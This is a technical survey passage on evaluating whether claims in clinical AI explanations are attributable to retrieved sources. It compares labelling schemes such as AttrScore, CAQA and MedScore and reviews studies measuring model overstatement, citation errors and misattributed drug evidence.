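Many systems attach a citation or a quotation to each claim, so the checker has to decide how much of the source counts as evidence. Suppose a model claims that "People with asthma should avoid non-selective beta blockers" and quotes only this part of P1 as support, "Non-selective beta blockers can provoke bronchospasm." The quote gives a reason for the advice but not the advice itself. The claim is therefore extrapolated if the checker uses only the quote, but attributable if the checker uses all of P1.

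Suppose the model cites P2 by mistake. P2 does not mention beta blockers, so a checker who reads only the cited passage finds no support for the claim. A checker who reads everything retrieved finds support in P1 and labels the claim attributable. The medical content is fine, but the citation is wrong.

The choice of which text a judge can check claims against can greatly change a score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found that the quotes Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37.1% of its claims about clinical guidelines, but the figure rose to 85.1% when a judge could also search the guideline sections the model had read.

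Zhang and colleagues chose the narrow boundary because it suits a clinician who has time to read only a quote, and they gave their judge only the question, the claim and its quotes. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of citations in summaries for analysts, uses an intermediate boundary, in which the evidence is one source sentence and the sentences immediately before and after it. The extra sentences help when a quote begins with "it" or leaves out a condition stated in the next sentence. The study is also more lenient than AIS, because it counts a statement as supported if the evidence covers "some or all" of it, while AIS requires support for all of it.

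Xu and colleagues argue that a checker should see everything the system retrieved. If it sees only the cited source, a weak source gets full marks if it contains the right statement. Their example is a physics answer that cites the script of a science-fiction film when a better source was available. A citation that supports part of a sentence can also get the lowest mark even though the system retrieved nothing better.

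Xu and colleagues built an automatic measure on this principle. Its scores for individual statements correlated at 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for an automated version of AIS. Two things weaken this comparison. The human raters followed Xu and colleagues' own guidelines, which cover redundancy and the credibility of sources as well as support. The new measure also ran on a stronger model, and another method using that model reached 0.61.

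Their annotators also recorded where each statement in 1,200 general-interest answers came from. The retrieved passages accounted for 87.0% of statements, earlier statements in the same answer for 9.3%, the model's own knowledge for 3.1% and the user's question for 0.6%. Xu and colleagues score citations only for statements in the first group, since the others have nothing in the retrieved passages to cite. That would be too lenient for a clinical support check, because a clinician would want to see a dose that the model supplied from memory marked as unattributed, and a conclusion drawn from earlier claims still needs checking against them.

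When a claim is judged against everything retrieved, it may be supported only by a passage the reader never sees, especially in products that display only the cited sources. A hospital choosing a system should therefore ask for two figures, support measured against all the retrieved passages and support measured against the cited ones alone. If the first is high and the second is low, the developer mainly needs to fix the citations.

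### Facts about the patient

P1 is about people with asthma in general. The claim "This man should avoid non-selective beta blockers" is attributable to P1 if the checker is allowed to take the man's asthma from the question. Otherwise the claim is extrapolated, because P1 contains no information about him in particular.

If the judge refused such premises, nearly every recommendation for an individual would count as extrapolated, unless the extractor first rewrote the claim in general terms, as Farrow and colleagues' extractor does. Most of the methods above let the judge see the question anyway. Jacovi and colleagues go furthest by counting a response as accurate if everything in it that needs grounding has a basis in the user's request or the document.

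A rule that accepts anything in the question as support is too broad for medicine, because a question can contain medical claims as well as patient facts. A doctor might write, "Beta blockers are safe in asthma, so which one should I give him?" An explanation that repeated the first half of that sentence would then count as grounded. A safer rule accepts only patient facts from the question.

Patient facts can be wrong too. The man's "asthma" might be a childhood diagnosis that no longer applies, and the label on the claim is only as reliable as that detail. The model may also add a detail, such as that the asthma is severe. An added detail can't serve as a premise if it appears in neither the question nor the record.

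A checker who uses patient facts has to include those that count against the claim. If the patient were pregnant, P2 would still appear to support giving her an ACE inhibitor. A checker who uses textbook knowledge to support a claim like c2 also has to use it here, where it counts against giving the drug.

### A strict and a permissive standard

Two of the many possible combinations of these decisions are enough to show how much a label depends on them. Both require support for the whole claim.

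- **Strict:** A claim is attributable only if a single passage (the cited one, if the explanation gives a citation) supports all of it for a reader who knows what the words mean but adds no other medical knowledge and no patient facts.
- **Permissive:** A claim is attributable if the retrieved passages together support all of it for a reader who may add patient facts from the question or record, and established textbook facts that the checker has written down and looked up.

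## Contradicted, extrapolated and unattributed claims

Labelling every claim that fails the chosen standard "unsupported" hides differences that matter to a clinician. An overstated warning may need only one word changed, and a dose given without a source may be correct, but advice that reverses a guideline could harm someone.

### Three questions in a fixed order

The definitions depend on what counts as addressing a claim. A passage addresses a claim if it contains at least part of what the claim asserts, something incompatible with it, or a premise for arguing for or against it. Sharing a topic is not enough. P2 mentions calcium-channel blockers, which include amlodipine, but nothing in P2 bears on amlodipine's starting dose.

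A checker can then assign the four labels by asking three questions:

1. Does any retrieved passage address the claim? If not, the claim is unattributed, whether or not it is true.
2. Does any passage conflict with the claim, so that the two cannot both be true of the same patients in the same circumstances? If so, the claim is contradicted.
3. Does the claim assert more than the passages support under the chosen standard? If so, the claim is extrapolated. If not, it is attributable.

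A claim can both conflict with a passage and overstate it. The question about conflict comes first because conflict is the more serious problem and should determine the label. Suppose P1 also contained the sentence "Selective beta blockers are an option with careful monitoring." Claim c3, that nobody with asthma should take any beta blocker, would then go beyond the warning in P1 and conflict with the added sentence.

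The strict and permissive standards differ only at question 3. Even a strict checker should use background knowledge for the first two questions, to find relevant passages and conflicts but not to support the claim. A checker that could not use the fact that propranolol is non-selective would find nothing in P1 about the claim "Propranolol is safe for this man," and would label dangerous advice unattributed instead of contradicted. To avoid the same error, the checker should search every retrieved passage for conflicts, even if only the cited one can count as support.

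Question 1 is easy to get wrong when a passage is about a similar drug. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim use the term "deceptive grounding" for clinical answers that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Every statement in such an answer comes from a real document, so the answer can pass checks for faithfulness, hallucination and citations. In a benchmark designed to provoke this failure, 13 models had failure rates from 8% to 87% under the hardest conditions. The checker therefore has to match the drug and the disease before comparing the findings. If a passage reports that drug Y halved relapses and the claim is that drug X did, the claim is unattributed. It would be extrapolated if a passage also gave some reason to expect the two drugs to act alike.

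Zhang and colleagues use a narrower first test, in which a claim can overstate a quote only if the quote makes the claim's point, rather than just supplying a premise for it.

### The labels for the running example

| Claim | Passage that addresses it | Strict standard | Permissive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1: Drugs that block both kinds of beta receptor can narrow the airways in asthma. | P1 | Attributable | Attributable |
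| c2: Propranolol is a poor choice for this man. | P1 | Extrapolated | Attributable |
| c3: Nobody with asthma should take any beta blocker. | P1 | Extrapolated | Extrapolated |
| c4: ACE inhibitors are reserved for patients in whom first-line drugs have failed. | P2 | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| c5: Amlodipine is usually started at 5 mg daily. | None | Unattributed | Unattributed |

The two standards differ only on c2, which needs a bridging premise and a patient fact. Adding a textbook fact would not make c3 supported, because c3 bans drugs that P1 does not warn against. P2 includes ACE inhibitors among the first-line drugs, which contradicts c4's claim that doctors hold them back until first-line drugs have failed.

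Claim c5 is true, but an invented dose of 50 mg would get the same label, because the passages mention neither. A contradicted claim can also be true if the passage is wrong.

### AttrScore and its middle label

Much of this vocabulary comes from AttrScore, the framework that Yue and colleagues proposed in 2023. Earlier evaluations had asked whether a reference supported an answer, or whether the support was full, partial or absent. Yue and colleagues wanted to name the kind of error instead, so that users could better understand the risk and developers could design a specific correction. Given a question, an answer and one reference, AttrScore assigns one of three labels:

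- **Attributable:** The reference fully supports the answer.
- **Extrapolatory:** The reference does not contain enough information to validate the answer.
- **Contradictory:** The answer contradicts information in the reference.

One of the paper's examples of a contradictory claim gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, while the cited page gives 3.81%. Anyone reusing the paper's annotation guidelines should know that the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory" are swapped, though the worked examples beneath them are correct.

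Labeled data was scarce, so Yue and colleagues made most of theirs out of datasets built for other purposes. They took questions from question-answering datasets, each with its answer and a passage containing the answer. One question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and an encyclopedia article on the phrase "thorn in the flesh" supports the answer, Paul. To make a contradictory example, they changed the answer to Phillip, or kept the answer and changed Paul to John in the article. To make an extrapolatory example, they replaced the article with another search result that lacked the answer, an article about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet.

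Yue and colleagues also converted the labels of existing datasets. They relabeled "not enough info" in fact-checking and "neutral" in NLI as extrapolatory. They did the same with "unproven" and "mixture" (partly true and partly false) in PubHealth, a collection of public health claims. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, they paired each claim labeled "not enough information" with a random sentence from the abstract of a different article and labeled the pair extrapolatory.

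The extrapolatory label therefore covers two situations that the four-way scheme separates. An article about a letter of the alphabet has no bearing on the apostles, so the claim about Paul is unattributed. In another example, the answer is that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhea. The reference describes a doctor who recommended a tomato blend for those illnesses, but does not date the belief. This claim is extrapolated because it builds on the reference and adds to it.

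Another conversion confused whether a claim is true with whether the article supports it. In one dataset of summaries, it labeled details that a summarizer had added as extrapolatory if they were true and contradictory if they were false. However, an article that doesn't mention a detail doesn't contradict it, even if the detail is false. A judge trained on such examples may learn to label claims using its background knowledge instead of the article.

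AttrScore's accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. On 242 answers from the search engine New Bing, GPT-4 without examples in the prompt had an F1 of 85.1 out of 100 overall but only 45.0 for contradictory answers, which models most often misclassified as attributable. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly grading its own output.

### Other published schemes

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives irrelevant evidence its own label. Its benchmark, CAQA, labels about 161,000 examples as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. An earlier version of the paper used "insufficient" instead of "partially supportive".

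The examples come from a knowledge graph. For each question, the full set of triples needed to reach the answer makes a supportive example, and edited copies of that set make the other kinds. Deleting a triple or a chain of triples makes an example partially supportive, replacing the answer with something else of the same type makes it contradictory, and substituting triples about unrelated things makes it irrelevant. ChatGPT then turned the sets into readable citations. In one partially supportive example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation only lists him as one of the film's stars.

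CAQA's partially supportive category resembles extrapolation but is narrower, because deleting a triple can only remove a fact and cannot produce a claim that turns "can provoke bronchospasm" into "provokes bronchospasm". Its contradictory label is broader than contradiction, because it applies when the evidence leads to a different answer, and two different answers may both be right. A passage that recommends a diuretic for hypertension does not conflict with a claim that recommends an ACE inhibitor, unless it also rules out other drugs. Hu and colleagues equate AttrScore's extrapolatory label with irrelevant, which fits the article about the alphabet but not the one about ketchup.

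The first version of *eTracer*, a method for checking biomedical answers, sorts claims by whether there is evidence for and against them. It compares each claim with individual source sentences and scores support as +1, refutation as −1 and neither as 0. A claim with only supporting evidence is faithful, one with only refuting evidence is hallucinated, one with both is ambiguous, and one with neither is unverified. The revised version, *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same three scores to whole sentences of the answer. Neither version has a category for overstatement, so c3 would probably be classed as unverified.

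Two medical schemes have labels similar to the four, under different names. MedScore had judged claims only true or false, and "false" could have many different causes. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended its labels to Supported, Refuted, No Evidence and Ambiguous, the last for claims on which the passages conflict. No Evidence still does not distinguish irrelevant passages from relevant but insufficient ones.

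The other scheme comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. In *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues describe how experts sorted 244 abstracts into supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral and irrelevant. Only supporting abstracts count toward the strict score, while partially supporting ones also count toward the relaxed score. The experts labeled each abstract separately, so the scheme does not directly give a single label for a claim judged against all the retrieved evidence together.

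In the table, ≈ marks an inexact match.

| Scheme | Attributable | Extrapolated | Contradicted | Unattributed | No equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | Entailment | ≈ Neutral | Contradiction | ≈ Neutral | |
| AttrScore (Yue and colleagues) | Attributable | ≈ Extrapolatory | Contradictory | ≈ Extrapolatory | |
| CAQA (Hu and colleagues) | Supportive | ≈ Partially supportive | ≈ Contradictory | Irrelevant | |
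| *eTracer*, first version | Faithful | ≈ Unverified | Hallucinated | ≈ Unverified | Ambiguous |
| Extended MedScore (Huang and colleagues) | Supported | ≈ No Evidence | Refuted | ≈ No Evidence | Ambiguous |
| BioGen (Gupta and colleagues) | Supporting | ≈ Partially supporting | Contradicting | ≈ Neutral, irrelevant | |

Even the unmarked matches depend on the standard of support. For example, NLI annotators may use common knowledge, so entailment is closer to the permissive standard than the strict one.

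Labels for partial support are inexact partly because they are applied to unsplit claims. One dataset used to test *Med-V1* includes the claim that four therapies reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covers only two of them. The dataset's label was neutral, while the model's was partial agreement. Splitting the claim by therapy removes the disagreement, because two of the resulting claims are attributable and two are unattributed.

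Finer labels make agreement harder. *Med-V1*'s three annotators each scored 100 claim-article pairs on its five-point scale, then settled on a consensus. Their individual scores matched the consensus on 54, 57 and 69 pairs. When the researchers merged the scale into support, neutral and contradiction, the matches rose to 73, 75 and 78. Dividing "neutral" into extrapolated and unattributed would probably reduce agreement somewhat too, so it is worth doing only if someone will act on the difference.

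### Hard cases

Guidelines can disagree, and a system may retrieve both sides. Suppose a third passage recommended ACE inhibitors only after first-line drugs had failed. It would support c4, while P2 would still contradict it. Under the three questions, c4 would be labeled contradicted. This is cautious, but the label alone would not show that the claim has a source. The checker should therefore attach both passages and note the disagreement. Such conflicts are not rare. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Huang and colleagues found that 3.7% to 6.6% of claims were ambiguous, depending on the retriever.

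Readers tend to miss such conflicts. Chu and colleagues asked 30 online participants whether they would cite sentences from AI-generated answers as written. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them, so participants should not have cited them. They correctly declined 27.9% of the time when the source had no highlights, 23.4% when the supporting evidence was highlighted and 51.9% when the contradicting evidence was highlighted too. The difference between the first two figures could easily be chance, but highlighting only the supporting evidence clearly didn't help. Human annotators made the highlights, so an automatic checker that made mistakes would probably help less.

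A superseded guideline needs different treatment, because the new edition replaces the old one. If the system retrieves both the 2015 and 2025 editions of a guideline, the checker should exclude the 2015 edition before asking the three questions. Otherwise it would label a claim that correctly follows the 2025 edition as contradicted. If the system retrieves only the 2015 edition, the claim is still labeled contradicted, even though it is right. That label is accurate for the retrieved text, and the error is in the retrieval.

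A later date does not prove that one document replaced another, since two professional societies can publish conflicting advice a year apart. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) accounts for this by sorting conflicts between passages by cause. It distinguishes verified changes over time from values that were altered without such a change, and leaves some conflicts unresolved.

A claim can also be partly correct. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), the claim is "The study involved 500 participants from 12 countries", but the source gives 500 volunteers from 8 nations. SEVA's verifier, the model that checks the claim, matches the number of participants, finds the mismatch in the number of countries and labels the whole claim not attributable. Splitting the claim gives an attributable claim about participants and a contradicted claim about countries. If such a claim can't be split without losing its meaning,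 the order of the questions means it is labelled contradicted.

A single scale from contradiction to agreement works badly for a statement that the source partly supports and partly contradicts. On *Med-V1*'s scale, for instance, a judge who weighed the two parts against each other might settle on 0, the score for an article that has no bearing on the claim. Annotators in *Where did you get that?* instead answer two separate questions, how much of the statement the source supports and whether the source refutes it, so they can record both partial support and a refutation.

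The last difficulty is how to label a claim about something the passage does not mention. P2 does not mention beta blockers, but it reads as a complete list of the first-line drugs, so it contradicts the claim "Beta blockers are first-line drugs for hypertension". If P2 had begun "First-line drugs include", the list might be incomplete and the claim would be unattributed. Yue and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the claim that the computer scientist Andrew Ng was an author of a particular paper. They label the claim contradictory because the reference gives the full author list and his name is not on it.

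Most medical passages leave out some relevant information. If a passage about a drug doesn't mention pregnancy, a model may write that the drug is safe in pregnancy. That claim is unattributed, and a checker who accepts it treats missing information as evidence of safety. A negative claim such as "No trial has compared these drugs" needs a passage that reports the absence of such trials, for example from a systematic review that searched for them.

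### Different labels, different repairs

When a claim is unattributed, the developer should first search again, since the evidence may exist outside the retrieved passages. Huang and colleagues checked the same set of medical answers with four retrievers, keeping GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of claims with no evidence fell from 26.0% with MedCPT, a widely used medical retriever, to 8.0% with Qwen3, a stronger general-purpose one, and the share of supported claims rose from 65.0% to 78.3%. Many of the missing sources were therefore already in the collection. If a second search finds nothing, the developer can remove the claim or mark it as coming from the model's own knowledge. *HallucinationHunter* offers both options for unsupported claims. Removal is not always safer, because the deleted sentence might be a correct warning.

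Ignoring unattributed claims is risky too. In Huang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3, flagging only refuted claims as errors caught 25.6% of the errors clinicians had identified. Also flagging claims with no evidence or conflicting evidence raised this to 55.8%, but fewer than half of the warnings were then correct.

An extrapolated claim already has a relevant source, so the simplest repair is usually to reword it. Changing c3 to "People with asthma should avoid non-selective beta blockers" makes it attributable. Rewording c2 to meet the strict standard would remove useful advice about this patient, so it is better to present a source for the bridging premise alongside P1, so that the clinician can see each step.

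Developers cannot plan these repairs if an audit reports only whether claims are contradicted. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims from a rare-disease system with the abstracts they cited. It classed 53% of the claims as entailed, 46% as neutral and 1% as contradicted. The paper therefore reports a non-contradiction rate of 99%, but a developer cannot tell from these figures how many of the neutral claims need rewording and how many need a new source. One of the two contradictions also looks doubtful under the definitions used here. The system had cited a review of CIDP, a chronic nerve disease, for a claim specific to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which is usually acute. A statement about one disease does not normally conflict with a statement about another, so the claim is more likely unattributed.

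When a passage contradicts a claim, the checker first has to find out which of the two is wrong. If the passage is current and applies to the patient, the correction may be small. *SEVA* suggests a fix along with its label, and in the example about the study, the fix is to change 12 to 8. Larger conflicts can affect the rest of the explanation. If the model had used c4 as its reason for choosing amlodipine over an ACE inhibitor, correcting c4 to match P2 would leave the explanation with no reason to prefer amlodipine. Amlodipine would still be a reasonable choice, but the checker would have to examine the recommendation again.

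## Ways a clinical claim goes beyond its source

An extrapolated claim can go beyond its source by dropping one word, such as "may", or by adding a whole fact, such as a dose. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each kind of extrapolation occurred when 14 models answered clinical questions and quoted guidelines as support.

### From claim to supporting quote

The study used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written with the same prompts. One approved them all, and the other approved 130 and suggested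 new wording for the other five.

A single model chose the guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models answered from the same sections, so differences in retrieval cannot explain differences in their results. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quote from a guideline after each clinical claim. Zhang and colleagues consider this setup close to a best case, because the guidelines contain the answer to every question.

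The check has four steps. First, software splits the answer into sentences, and a model keeps those that make a clinical claim. It does not split them further, so one "claim" here may contain several atomic facts. Second, software looks for a citation attached to the claim. Third, it searches for the quote in the cited section, ignoring differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. Finally, a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads the question, the claim and its quotes, and chooses one of four verdicts:

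- **Fully supported:** The quotes support every point in the claim.
- **Partially supported:** The quotes address at least one point but do not support them all.
- **Not supported:** The quotes support none of the points.
- **Contradicted:** The quotes conflict with at least one point, even if they support others.

The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that passed each step, for six of the 14 models. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

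| Model | Has a citation | Has a word-for-word quote | At least partially supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
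| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Many of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims failed early because it often left out the citation or misquoted the guideline. Claude Opus 5 had neither problem, and all 1,065 of its quotes passed the word-for-word check, but they fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. An accurate quote is therefore poor evidence that a claim is supported. Claude Opus 5's other two runs scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4's three runs scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%, so the gap between the two models is much larger than the variation between runs.

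Sentence length explains part of the gap, since longer sentences usually have more points to support. About half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But a gap remains among claims of fewer than 25 words, where the quotes fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

### Four kinds of shortfall

When the quotes supported a claim only partially or not at all, the judge also recorded the kind of shortfall. It first checked whether the quotes contained the claim's point. If they didn't, it recorded an unsupported addition. If they did but the claim went further, it chose among three kinds of overstatement.

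The examples in this table were composed for illustration. The counts combine the published figures for all 14 models.

| Kind of shortfall | Source | Claim | Number (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Drug A lowers blood pressure. | Drug A lowers blood pressure within two weeks. | 2,725 (86.6%) |
| Strength inflation | Doctors may consider drug A. | Doctors should prescribe drug A. | 293 (9.3%) |
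| Scope inflation | Adults with diabetes should take drug A. | All adults should take drug A. | 115 (3.7%) |
| Causal upgrade | People who took drug A had fewer falls. | Drug A prevents falls. | 12 (0.4%) |

Additions were by far the most common, even though the instructions gave priority to the other kinds. The judge had to record an overstatement if a claim overstated one point and added another. Contradictions were rarer still, with two among 7,049 quoted claims.

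In one of the study's examples of an addition, Claude Opus 5 claimed that a patient should be counseled on taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. The quote covers the counseling, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A clinician who checks the quote would find most of the advice confirmed and might not notice that the timing is missing.

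The other example, from GLM-5.2, is about statins, which lower LDL cholesterol. The claim is that high-intensity statins are preferred for patients at high cardiovascular risk because they can lower LDL by at least 50%, and it gives dose ranges for atorvastatin and rosuvastatin. The quote names both drugs as preferred for these patients and mentions "high-intensity LDL-C reductions", but omits the doses and the 50% figure. The missing doses are the more serious omission. Cardiologists use "high-intensity" to mean a reduction of at least 50%, so a reader who knows the term can supply that figure, but the doses need a source. The judge could not make this distinction because it was not allowed to use outside knowledge.

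An unsupported addition can be either an unattributed claim or an extrapolated one. The aspirin sentence splits into two claims. The claim about dose and purpose is attributable, while the claim about timing is unattributed if the quote is the only evidence. Zhang and colleagues' judge would probably also label claim c2, that propranolol is a poor choice for this man, an addition, but c2 is extrapolated under the strict standard.

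The three overstatements match the extrapolated label more closely. Claim c3, that nobody with asthma should take any beta blocker, omits the word "non-selective" from P1 and turns "should be avoided" into a ban. When a claim overstates its source in several ways, the judge checks for a causal upgrade, then scope, then strength, and records the first that fits. It would probably classify c3 as scope inflation, although that category is defined by a wider group of patients, and c3 widens the group of drugs.

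Scope inflation also requires the claim to loosen or drop a condition in the quote. If a guideline recommends a drug for people with diabetes and the claim recommends it for people with kidney disease, the claim has replaced the condition. The judge records this as an addition because the quote doesn't mention kidney disease. The distinction helps editors repair claims. They can restore a dropped condition from the quote, but a claim about a different group of patients needs its own evidence.

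### Missing quotes and missing evidence

Most of the evidence missing from the quotes was in the guideline sections the models had already read. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partially supported claim with additions, along with the question and all the sections the answering model had read. DeepSeek had to copy out passages that supported the claim, and software checked that the copied text appeared in the guideline. For Opus 5, the search found support for 316 of 345 claims (91.6%). Adding these to the claims that were already fully supported gives the 85.1% in the table.

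The main problem was therefore the choice of quotes. Opus 5 usually had a guideline passage that supported the extra detail but did not show it to the reader. The detail may have come from its training rather than from that passage. Either way, a developer could fix many of these claims by adding a second quote, without changing the advice or searching for new documents.

The search helped Claude Haiku 4.5 much less, raising its rate from 24.9% to 38.6%. The search covered only claims that already had a word-for-word quote with partial support, and more than half of Haiku's claims did not reach that stage.

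After the search, 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims still lacked full support. Thirteen had no usable quote, two had quotes that supported none of their points, and 29 had additions for which the search found no support. The other 54 were overstatements, which is more than half of the 98 and 8% of all the claims. The search did not cover overstatements, so another section may justify some of the stronger wording. A developer would have to change the remaining overstatements.

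The instruction to keep quotes short also contributed. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim instead of a "SHORT" one, and changed nothing else. Among claims with a word-for-word quote, the share that was fully supported rose for all 14 models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and quotes became about 27% longer. Across all claims, the fully supported share reached 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. It fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1-mini because that model produced fewer citations and copied its quotes less accurately.

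Longer quotes take longer to read, which shorter claims would avoid. If Opus 5 had put the aspirin's starting time in its own sentence, it could have attached a separate short quote to that sentence.

### How many overstatements go unnoticed

All of these figures depend on the judge, so two of the study's authors labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. The judge classed 30 of the pairs as fully supported, 30 as partially supported and 10 as neither. The authors agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.853) and with the judge (0.858 and 0.810). Whenever either author disagreed with the judge, they gave the claim more credit. One upgraded four of the 30 partial verdicts to full support, and the other upgraded five. The judge may therefore be slightly too strict, and the models' real rates slightly higher.

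Two other judge models produced a similar ranking. GPT-5-mini found full support for 38.9% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's. Grok 4.3 found full support for 29.6% and 64.1%, and the main judge for 37.8% and 76.9%.

The kinds assigned to shortfalls are less certain than the verdicts, because the authors checked only the verdicts. Additions were clearly the most common kind, making up 87% to 93% of shortfalls under all three judges. But the number of scope inflations ranged from 71 with Grok 4.3 to 166 with GPT-5-mini.

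The human check was also too small to rule out that the judge missed many overstatements. Neither author overturned any of the 30 verdicts of full support, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The judge gave 3,902 such verdicts across the 14 models. If 10% were wrong, it could have missed nearly 400 overstatements, almost as many as the 420 it found.

There is good reason to suspect that judges miss some. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested whether judges notice when a claim becomes stronger but its source stays the same. They built 198 pairs of claims, mostly from existing collections of cited answers on many subjects. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage. The passage supports the first claim, while the second is slightly too strong in one of five ways:

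- **Relation:** An association becomes a cause, or a risk becomes a certainty.
- **Certainty:** One passage reports that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the claim drops the "may".
- **Scope:** A trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, becomes evidence about all patients with status epilepticus.
- **Time:** A dated finding or a prediction becomes a statement about the present.
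- **Number:** A passage puts the number of people infected by each Ebola patient at about 1.5 to 2.0, and the claim gives it as 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for the last two, but both matter in medicine. A recommendation that a guideline makes "as of 2019" may no longer hold, and replacing a dose range with its upper limit could harm a frail patient.

Four judge models scored each claim separately. When asked simply whether the source supported the claim, they failed to score the supported claim higher than the one that went beyond the source in 47.2% of cases. Ties counted as failures because equal scores don't distinguish the accurate claim from the other. When the judges were told to consider whether the source justified the strength of the claim, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. Listing the five kinds of excess in the prompt did no better than mentioning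 strength alone.

These rates come from pairs chosen to be difficult, so they do not show how often judges fail on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues' judge was also explicitly told to look for overstatement, which makes it more like the judges with the better prompt. Those judges still failed on about a quarter of the pairs, so the 420 overstatements are probably an undercount.

### Correlation presented as cause

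Medical explanations are largely about causes, so it matters when a claim turns a correlation into a cause. Suppose a study finds that people who use stronger inhalers have more asthma attacks. The inhalers might be harmful, but doctors also prescribe stronger inhalers to people whose asthma is worse. The study therefore does not support a claim that the inhalers cause attacks, even though the claim uses the study's terms and gets the direction of the correlation right. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a claim checker for biomedical answers, warns that passages reporting correlations can seem to support claims about causes or treatments without justifying them.

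Zhang and colleagues found only 12 causal upgrades, but few were possible in their materials. The judge could record one only if the quote itself described an association, and guidelines consist largely of recommendations.

Models produce many more unsupported causes when asked to explain an event. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 14,922 explanations of days when a college student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level. The evidence came from phones, other sensors and the students' own reports. Three small models were asked what might have caused each drop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no descriptions of overreach.

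Unsupported causes were the largest problem. On the three items about causes, such as treating a correlation as a cause, the judge found overreach 30% to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset. There were almost no timing errors. The models usually described the day correctly, then attributed it to stress, fatigue or a disrupted routine that nobody had recorded. Telling them to stay within the evidence reduced the overall overreach score by 37% to 42%. Giving them more data did not reliably help, because the added details sometimes led to new unsupported explanations.

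Zhu and colleagues also point out that cautious wording does not make a claim grounded. "This may reflect stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the record concerns stress. A checker that searches only for words such as "may" and "could" would accept it.

The audit is indirect evidence about clinical explanations, since the models worked from personal records and not from retrieved medical literature. The judgments are also uncertain, since two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations and agreed in 75 cases on whether there was any overreach. Still, a doctor who asks why a patient has a symptom is asking for the same kind of explanation. Suppose the man in the running example starts an ACE inhibitor and develops a cough. A guideline could support the claim that ACE inhibitors can cause a cough, and his record could confirm the timing. The drug would then be a plausible cause, but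 asthma also causes coughing, so "The drug caused his cough" would be extrapolated.

### Evidence about another drug, disease or group

A claim can repeat a passage's finding exactly and still be unsupported if the passage is about something else. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines when models present evidence about one drug as evidence about another.

Models with extra medical or biomedical training had failure rates of up to 86.7% under the benchmark's hardest conditions, about the highest among the 13 models. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialization made the problem worse.

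Removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents stopped the models from attributing evidence to the wrong drug, but every remaining failure was a fabrication. Filtering the documents may therefore replace one kind of unsupported answer with another, unless the model also learns to report that it found no evidence.

The problem was less common outside the benchmark. In a RAG system already in use, 7.8% of answers about 740 drug-disease pairs attributed evidence to the wrong drug or disease, and the rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A likely reason is that new drugs have few publications of their own, so a search returns more passages about older, similar drugs. Clinicians also know less about new drugs, which would make the error harder for them to spot.

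One check was used to find answers whose cited evidence did not apply to the drug or disease in the question. According to human labels, 97.0% of the answers it flagged had this problem, and it flagged 98.7% of all the answers that had it. Caruzzo and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no existing evaluation framework included such a check. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues published instructions that cover part of the problem, telling the judge to reject a claim that applies the quote's words to a different subject or condition.

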